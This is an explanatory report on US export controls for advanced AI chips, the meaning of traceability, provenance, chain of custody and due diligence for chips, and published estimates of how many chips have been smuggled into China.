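# Traceability and provenance rules for AI chips, and the smuggled market they face

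## AI chips, the controls on them and their route to a data centre

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The United States has restricted sales of the most capable ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have still taken large numbers there. In response, officials, lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to trace individual chips from the factory to the data centre where they run. How far the chips can be traced depends on how companies make and sell them, and on which of their movements US law covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls.

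### From wafer to rack

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first developed for video games. A GPU carries out thousands of calculations at once. This suits neural networks because training them is mostly matrix multiplication, which splits easily into pieces that can run side by side.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips that matter for export controls. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Software explains much of this position. Programmers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2006, and a customer who switches to AMD, Huawei or a cloud company's in-house chip has to adapt working code. More than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and Nvidia's other tools, according to *Business*, a chapter of the company's annual report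 for fiscal 2026.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. It orders its most advanced chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), though it also lists Samsung among its foundries, the firms that make chips to other companies' designs. AMD orders its AI chips from TSMC as well. Very few firms can make leading-edge chips, because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on process knowledge that takes decades to build up. AI chips are therefore easiest to count at the start of the supply chain, where one designer and one manufacturer handle most of them.

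TSMC prints the circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into individual dies. A packaging process called CoWoS then sets each die beside stacks of fast memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle assembly and testing. A server maker typically puts eight of the finished chips into one machine, together with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia's larger product, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled rack. GZERO Media reports that some of these machines are the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds. The chips therefore usually cross borders inside a server or a rack.

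### From the server maker to the user

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several parallel sales channels for manufactured chips. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply a great many resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world. The company that ends up owning the server may be a cloud provider that rents out remote access to its computing power, sometimes to a customer in another country.

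The table follows one chip along the longest of these routes.

| Stage | Change of owner | Change of place | Who keeps a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging | Nvidia buys the output | Between plants, mostly in Asia | Foundry, packager and Nvidia: production and order records |
| Board assembly and testing | Usually none | To the contract manufacturer | Manufacturer and Nvidia |
| Server maker | Yes | To the server factory, often abroad | Buyer and seller: purchase order and invoice; carrier: air waybill or bill of lading |
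| Distributor | Yes | To a warehouse | The same papers, in the hands of a new pair of companies |
| Reseller | Yes | Often none, if the goods ship straight to the customer | Reseller and distributor |
| Data-centre operator | Yes | To the data centre | Operator: receiving report; seller: the buyer's statement of intended use |
| Cloud customer | None | None | Operator: customer account |
| Second-hand sale | Yes | Possibly to another country | The two parties, if they choose to |

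Each company in this chain knows the firm it bought from and the firm it sold to, but nobody has a record of the whole sequence. The US government sees more when goods leave the United States, because the exporter or its freight forwarder must first file the details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all consult the filing. But a server that a factory in Taiwan ships to Malaysia is not exported from the United States, so no such filing exists for it. Even where BIS has licence applications and export filings, Avellar and Grunewald point out, these show cumulative shipments and not what is in a given building today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require a buyer to keep inventory logs.

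Nvidia's accounts suggest how soon after a sale its chips become hard to trace. Many of its direct customers are Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for others. In *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers. That estimate is enough for investors, but it doesn't identify individual chips or their owners. Nvidia may know more about individual orders than it publishes.

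Nvidia's sales are also shifting towards buyers who are harder to track. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of its data-centre sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought the remaining $47.5 billion. Sales to this more varied group had grown 195% in a year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers.

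### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

US law sorts the movements of a chip into three types, and a licence for one does not necessarily cover the others. An export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A re-export is a shipment "from one foreign country to another foreign country", according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within one foreign country. This does not require a sale, so an operator that puts its servers to a different use may have made a transfer even if the servers stay where they are.

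Suppose a Taiwanese factory ships a server to a data centre in Singapore, which is a re-export. The data centre later sells the server to another company in Singapore, which is an in-country transfer, and the new owner sends it to Shenzhen, which is another re-export. BIS claims authority over all three steps, even though the server has never been in the United States.

The US claim to control AI chips abroad rests on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover everything in the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located". They also cover some goods made entirely abroad, if the goods are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. Because chip design and manufacture both rely heavily on American tools, this foreign direct product rule brings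 a GPU made in Taiwan under US law. For many goods, BIS disregards American content worth no more than 25% of a foreign-made product, but an advanced AI chip that is subject to the EAR remains so inside a foreign-made board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

US agencies sum up the principle as "the law follows the goods", a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald quote. A foreign reseller is liable under it just as an American one is. Whether a sale of goods subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the use. Legal authority over foreign companies does not guarantee enforcement. BIS can fine a foreign company by its own decision, but an arrest requires an indictment and usually an extradition. The US rules have very little force inside China. GZERO Media notes that vendors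 there are free to sell restricted chips, and that Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them on the public record.

### How the rules measure a chip

Controls on "advanced" chips need a definition of advanced. BIS's main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. TPP is calculated from the chip's theoretical maximum speed, at whichever bit length gives the highest result, and excludes the shortcuts that let a chip skip zeros. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the usual unit for comparing AI computing power, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations per second, which gives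 the same TPP. The threshold that BIS set in 2023 for its strictest category is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

Press coverage of the November 2026 rule, which uses a figure of 12 million TPP, provides a check. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

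TPP does not take memory into account, so the H100 and the H200 score alike even though the H200's larger, faster memory makes it considerably better at some AI work. BIS has therefore added other criteria over time, including performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip), memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips.

### The controls since 2022

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China and Russia. On 7 October 2022 BIS issued general rules with new control categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, variants whose slower links between chips kept them outside the new categories.

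BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by changing the thresholds. The revised rule (BIS, 2023), which took effect on 17 November, also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because chips sold there might be re-exported. Sellers also needed a licence to supply any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated.

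In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies were to comply from 15 May. Two days before that, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The formal rescission took another eighteen months, during which exporters could not be sure which older provisions still applied. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China remained in force (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

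Policy on direct sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory, to fit under the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on it too, and Nvidia (2025) booked a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the US government began granting H20 licences, but Nvidia reported only about $60 million in revenue under them, compared with $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter in which the requirement was imposed. The Chinese government had meanwhile encouraged its companies to buy from domestic suppliers.

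In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to China, with a 25% cut for the US government. BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS considers exports of such chips from the United States case by case, but still presumes that it will refuse re-exports and in-country transfers. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to a licensed Chinese buyer. By December 2026 US chipmakers had approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 chips of this class, including AMD's MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. That figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, and in November Nvidia was still forecasting no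 revenue from data-centre processors in China.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS (2026) extended the controls beyond chip shipments to include remote access through data centres in third countries, and finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from its regulations.

### Who may buy

Whether a buyer needs a licence depends mainly on where the hardware will be installed and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A German company equipping a data centre in Germany doesn't need one, and neither does an American company in the United States, as long as neither intends to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The same is true in most rich allied countries.

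Shipments to about 45 countries require a licence, up from about 40 before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The additions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted than in most countries. US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS presumes approval of licence applications for the United Arab Emirates, and certain listed companies there need no licence.

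Buyers in Macau and in the arms-embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, are effectively barred. The group has 22 members, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sales to these buyers are legal with a licence, but BIS presumes that it will refuse one. The main exception for China is the H200 and its equivalents. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary faces the same restrictions as its parent. BIS can also blacklist individual companies, as it recently did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm under investigation for diverting chips to China.

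The 2023 rule covers shipments "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, and the meaning of "for" is disputed. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS asserts that the 2023 rule has always covered hardware that such a company bought through someone else, and hardware in a foreign data centre where it was the main remote user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS now advises companies that broke the rule by reading "for" more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some data centres in Southeast Asia that their operators thought were lawful were in breach from the day the servers arrived.

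Suppliers can also be stricter than the rules. GZERO Media reports that after the November rule, Nvidia had the firms that build its servers stop sending them to every newly added country except Brazil, although buyers in the other four may still apply for licences.

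## What traceability, provenance, chain of custody and due diligence mean for a chip

Export rules set conditions on where a chip goes, who owns it and how it is used. Officials and companies need records to check those conditions after a sale, and proposals for keeping such records use the terms traceability, provenance, chain of custody and due diligence. People often use these terms loosely, but each requires different evidence, and a chip can meet the requirements of one but not another.

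### The four terms

ISO (2020), the international standards body, defines traceability as the ability to trace a product's history, application, location or source throughout the supply chain. This covers tracing both backwards and forwards, and for chips it helps to separate the two. In the narrower sense, traceability is the ability to follow an identified chip forwards from manufacture, through every holder and place, to its present use. The test is whether someone can pick a serial number from Nvidia's production records and find out where that chip is today.

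Provenance is the documented origin and past ownership of a chip, traced back from where the chip is now. The *provenance* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. Changes matter because technicians repair chips and move them between machines. The owner of a chip in a Jakarta rack can show how it got there if the reseller handed over all the earlier invoices, even if Nvidia lost track of the chip when it left the distributor. NIST acknowledges that organisations generally struggle to obtain this information. One obstacle is that a full history reveals a company's suppliers and customers. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out a framework meant to make traceability verifiable while protecting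 proprietary information.

An annex to ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020) calls chain of custody "a chain of responsibility for the custodianship of materials or products" and warns against equating it with traceability. For a chip, it means an unbroken record of who held the chip and when, with both sides confirming each transfer. If a distributor records sending 100 servers and the reseller records receiving 96, one of them has to account for the missing four. A tracking device might find those servers, but it would not establish who was responsible for them. Custody can follow legal ownership or physical control. With AI chips, different companies often have ownership and control. For example, a leasing company may own servers that a second firm houses and a third operates.

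Due diligence is the set of checks that a seller must make on a buyer, a use and a destination, before and after a sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under BIS guidance, a "red flag" such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business creates a duty to inquire, and a seller may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller intended to divert them. A seller can therefore do its due diligence properly and the chip may still end up in Shenzhen.

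### Four models from the commodity trade

Timber, coffee and palm oil traders have used chain-of-custody schemes for decades, mostly to support claims about how a good was produced. The schemes differ mainly in how much mixing of goods they allow. ISO recognises five models, and *Choosing the right chain of custody model for supply chain impact*, published by ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, lists six. Both lists include the same four basic models, and the others are variants that allow mixing under tighter conditions.

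Under the identity preserved model, goods from a single source stay physically apart from all others through the whole chain. In ISO's example, every company that handles lamb from farm A keeps it separate, so the final seller can name the farm. The segregated model lets companies mix certified goods from several sources, but never with uncertified goods. A garment maker can then promise 100% recycled fibre without knowing which supplier it came from.

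Under mass balance, a company may physically mix certified and uncertified goods, but it must use its accounts to limit how much it sells as certified. ISO gives the example of a palm oil company that takes in 40 tonnes of certified oil and 60 tonnes of ordinary oil. It may sell at most 40 tonnes under a mass-balance claim, and those 40 tonnes need not contain any particular share of certified oil.

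Book and claim separates the record from the goods altogether. Producers sell certificates, and a buyer who holds one can claim the benefit while using ordinary goods. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), a newer part of the standard on this model, recommends it for things that are hard to keep apart, such as renewable power in an electricity grid.

The looser models work because the benefit arises at the source. Someone who pays extra for certified palm oil supports a better-run plantation, whichever bottle the oil ends up in. ISO calls this a market-based expectation, meaning that the market as a whole fulfils the label's claim. An item-based expectation is stricter because the claim must be true of the particular item the buyer receives.

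### Which models suit a chip

Most AI chips come from the same designer and the same foundry, and the export rules are mainly about where the chips go after they are made. A chip scheme has to continue for as long as the chip is useful, because an owner can divert it years after a lawful sale, whereas a commodity scheme can stop at the final customer.

Mass balance fails for this reason. Suppose a reseller buys 1,000 identical chips and sells 900 to lawful customers and 100 to a smuggler. It could truthfully report that 90% of its sales were lawful, but those sales would not offset the 100 chips sold to the smuggler. Book and claim would be worse, because it would let a company in Shenzhen run a smuggled chip and buy a certificate of lawful use from a data centre in Osaka.

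Segregation is useful in limited cases, such as a warehouse that keeps stock for licensed buyers apart from other stock. But it treats the units within each group as interchangeable, so a dishonest holder can swap one chip for another of the same model without changing the total.

That leaves identity preservation, in a stricter form than the commodity version. Because so many chips share the same source, a regulator needs to identify each unit. This is possible because every advanced chip has a serial number and a unique cryptographic key. Cost is also less of an obstacle than in farming. ISEAL warns that traceability can exclude small producers, who pay more for it per unit of goods, but the cost of keeping a record for each chip is small compared with the chip's value of tens of thousands of dollars.

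Individual identity also makes some mistakes easier to repair. Under ISO's rules, a company may use the same chain-of-custody model as its supplier or a looser one, but never a stricter one, because goods such as coffee can't be separated by origin once they are mixed. If a reseller sells a pallet of chips without recording the serial numbers, a later owner can still read the numbers and identify the chips, but can't establish where they were in the meantime, so the gap in the custody record remains.

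Some gaps may be tolerable, because US policy aims to limit China's total computing power and a few hundred missing chips make little difference to that total. A regulator with few staff might reasonably settle for estimating the rate of loss. Avellar and Grunewald propose using documents to trace only a random sample of exported chips, because following every chip through every reseller is not feasible. But sampling still requires chips to be individually identified, and the licence requirement applies to each shipment, however small the average loss.

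The arithmetic of mass balance is worth keeping. ISO requires companies to reconcile the quantities they receive with those they supply and those left in stock. A distributor that bought 1,000 chips, sold 940 and has 10 in stock must explain what happened to the other 50, and an auditor can ask about them without knowing any serial numbers. Even a rough count can help. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who visits a building too small for the chips it supposedly houses has good reason to investigate.

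Accounting by quantity becomes more useful once an operator rents out computing power. ISO's standard excludes services, but rented computing resembles grid electricity because customers draw on a shared pool and it rarely matters which chip ran which job. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors use allocation logs and bills to add up how much computing each customer received, which records of the chips' movements don't show.

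### Location, holder and use

A rule about chips may concern where the chip is, who holds it, or what it is used for. US law covers location for exports and re-exports, and covers holder and use for in-country transfers as well. Avellar and Grunewald sort their proposed checks in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise treats locating chips and verifying that known chips are not running a large training job as separate goals.

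Other proposals combine the three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to pause dangerous AI training. It describes chain of custody for chips as a record of where each chip goes, who controls it and how it is used, and it classes customer checks as a form of traceability. One database could hold all of this information, but one correct entry would not show that the others are correct, because the evidence for each comes from a different source.

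An inspector can establish a chip's location by a visit or, if the chip is working, by a remote measurement. Neither requires access to the owner's business secrets.

Who holds a chip is partly a legal question, and the answer can change without the chip moving. If a Chinese group buys the company that owns a data centre in Penang, the chips stay on their racks and on the same company's books, but that company now has a Chinese ultimate parent, so a supplier needs a licence to send it more. A rule also has to specify which holder it means, since the owner, host, operator and cloud customer may be four different companies.

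Use is the hardest to establish. It can change within minutes, and the best evidence is in logs that operators and their customers regard as confidential. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to tell what a chip is doing from outside signs such as power consumption. They suggest that an operator could account for enough of its chips' working hours that the unexplained hours would be too few for a forbidden training run. That method only suits uses that need a lot of computing. Weapons research may not need much, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so a customer could do it while staying below any threshold.

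It is easier to establish who holds a chip and how it is used once the chip can be identified and its location is known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts unique identifiers and a chip registry in the first phase of a proposed international agreement, and chain of custody with random audits in the second. Scher and Thiergart would locate chips at a known starting point, such as the factory, and keep them under observation from there. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

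### Five hard cases

The following hypothetical cases show how the four notions come apart.

| Case | Traceability | Provenance | Chain of custody | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully traced chip in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Fails unless the operator checked the customer |
| Chip taken out of its server and sold alone | Fails if the record lists only servers | Fails if the chip has no papers of its own | Broken at the removal | Fails unless the seller checked the new buyer |
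| Warranty replacement | Satisfied if the record covers both chips | Satisfied if the new chip's papers include any earlier use | At risk while the old chip travels back | Earlier checks still apply |
| Stock of a bankrupt cloud company | Satisfied until the stock is sold | Satisfied | Interrupted | Fails until someone checks the new buyer |
| Chip with forged papers at its lawful site | Fails on paper, though the chip is easy to find | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether the seller ignored red flags |

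In the Malaysian case, the operator's records may be perfect. The chips are on their racks, the operator owns them, and both parties signed for every transfer. When a customer in Shanghai rents the chips over the network, no chip moves and nobody new takes custody, so even the most complete tracing system would record no change. Only a check on the customer can show who is using the chips. The customer's identity may also matter for the original shipment, because BIS reads its 2023 rule as having required a licence if the servers were mainly for that customer.

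If someone removes a chip from an eight-chip server and sells it, a list of server serial numbers won't show the loss, because the server is still in place. To catch the removal, the record has to list each chip under its board, each board under its server and each server under its rack. It also has to treat removing a chip as an event that someone must report. Even if the sale is lawful, the chip's history stays in the papers of a server the buyer doesn't own, and the buyer has only a readable serial number.

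Data centres routinely replace chips under warranty. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The record must track the removed chip as well as its replacement. The removed chip is the greater risk because it leaves its lawful site, passes through a carrier and a repair depot, and may return to the market after refurbishment. A dishonest operator could also report working chips as failures and sell them. An unusually high replacement rate would be a warning sign, although one research centre's figure is a weak baseline for commercial data centres, which may run their chips harder.

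When a cloud company goes bankrupt, its chips may be exactly where the records place them, with a complete history. But an administrator or lender who took no part in the original sale now controls them, and the staff who kept the inventory may have left, so nobody can properly confirm the handover. The supplier's earlier checks were on a customer that is no longer in charge and did not cover the bidders for its assets. The administrator also has a duty to raise money for creditors, and a buyer who means to smuggle the chips may be able to offer the most. US export law still applies to the sale, but an insolvency practitioner in another country may never have heard of it.

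A chip can have forged papers without having been diverted. A reseller might invent an earlier owner to hide where it got its stock, then deliver the chip to the declared data centre, where it stays. A location check would find nothing wrong, but the provenance would be false, and so would the chain of custody, because the supposed owner never confirmed a transfer. The forgery may itself be an offence.

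A 2026 criminal case involves the reverse situation. US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas carrying manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only compared stickers with the paperwork could have accepted those replicas and rejected the genuine chip with the forged invoice.

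## How many chips are smuggled, and at what price

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. Researchers estimate the number from criminal cases, press investigations and market listings, but their ranges are wide. Prices are easier to learn because traders in Shenzhen quote them to reporters, though a quote is weaker evidence than a sale.

### Epoch AI's estimate

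The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch converts each chip model to H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and Epoch's case figures imply roughly 2.5 for a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The median number of physical chips is about 466,000. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

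On these figures, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Epoch's comparisons imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it had bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. All the H20 chips China imported before the United States restricted them in April 2025 came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate for smuggled chips.

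Epoch estimates the total in two ways. It counts chips that left the lawful supply chain (diversion) and separately estimates how many chips traders sold inside China (resale). The two figures should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user.

### Counting from the cases

Epoch's diversion count covers twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student and six chips. The alleged Super Micro scheme (141,000 H100-equivalents) and an apparent shortfall of chips in Megaspeed's data centres (111,000) account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents.

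Neither the Super Micro case nor the Megaspeed case has been proved. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, whom prosecutors accuse of masterminding the scheme, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company. Prosecutors allege that most of them went on to China, but the only specific figure they give is $510 million. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes zero to 50,000 chips. It then reduces the total for its whole list by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reports.

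The result still has to be scaled up to include smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch assumes, as its central case, that about 25% of diversion has come to light, based partly on research into tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a smuggler once usually reveals earlier shipments too. The report's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. This discrepancy barely affects the central estimate of smuggling, but it does affect the low end.

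A simplified version of the calculation shows how much rests on this rate. Take three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, which gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Removing a fifth leaves 153,000 that came to light and did reach China. Then:

total smuggled = 153,000 ÷ share of diversion detected

| Share detected | Total, starting from 153,000 | Total if all 282,000 alleged had reached China |
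|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 1,128,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 353,000 |

Epoch's own diversion estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input. It has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle column nearly reproduces this estimate. The simplified total also depends on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. At a 25% detection rate, it is about 430,000 if none did and about 790,000 if all did.

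The weak point is the use of one detection rate for smuggling of every size. A 25% rate implies that the undetected trade is three times as large as all the known cases combined. Hundreds of small dealers might add up to that. But a scheme worth billions of dollars leaves more traces than a student with six chips, and if investigators have already found most of the big schemes, dividing the known cases by 25% overstates the total. On the other hand, there may be other large cases that nobody has made public. Epoch notes that a long time passed between the US government's hold on shipments to Super Micro's alleged front company and the indictment.

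### Counting from the market

The count of resold chips starts with the number of traders. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

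Based on such reports, Epoch assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which multiply to roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these vendors because the users arrange the smuggling themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. The model's actual estimate is higher because a few very large vendors raise the average. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in three months of 2025.

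Estimates based on vendor counts can include the same chips more than once, because many sellers are middlemen who hold no stock. If a reporter visits three middlemen who offer the same server from the same warehouse, and each describes the deal as its own, the model will count the chips three times.

The resale route gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages the simulated results of the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from them pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two routes are largely unrelated. They probably are mostly unrelated, since the share of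 schemes that prosecutors uncover has little to do with the number of stalls in Shenzhen. But both routes depend on press reports, and some cases appear in both.

### How far other estimates agree

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). For the underlying study, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate for 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same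 conversion to H100-equivalents as Epoch.

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 90% interval | 17,000–772,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 123,000–388,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| 90% interval | 13,000–599,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

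For 2024 and 2025 together, ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch's is 663,000. These medians need not equal the sum of the yearly medians. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67% and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells.

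The overlap among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch took the structure of its resale model and several of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 50,000 to 85,000 chips on that one route. Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port without entering the local economy.

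In September 2026 C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, added evidence from procurement and shipping records. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were usually hard to spot because the buyers bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars and bought through little-known companies. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

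The Hong Kong importer Profit New Limited handled $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance, and some had suspiciously round declared values.

These sums are tiny compared with the billions of dollars in Epoch's cases. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and believes its totals are almost certainly too low. Its records are of little use for estimating volume, but they show buyers and routes without relying on traders' claims. Tom's Hardware points out that the group gets most of its funding from the US government, though anyone with access to the same records could check the individual contracts.

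### Nvidia's denials

For much of this period, Nvidia maintained that few or no chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Computex trade fair in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Tom's Hardware reported. He also dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop.

That July the Financial Times found that traders had sold about $1 billion of restricted chips in China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper drew on sales contracts, company documents and interviews, and found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew of them.

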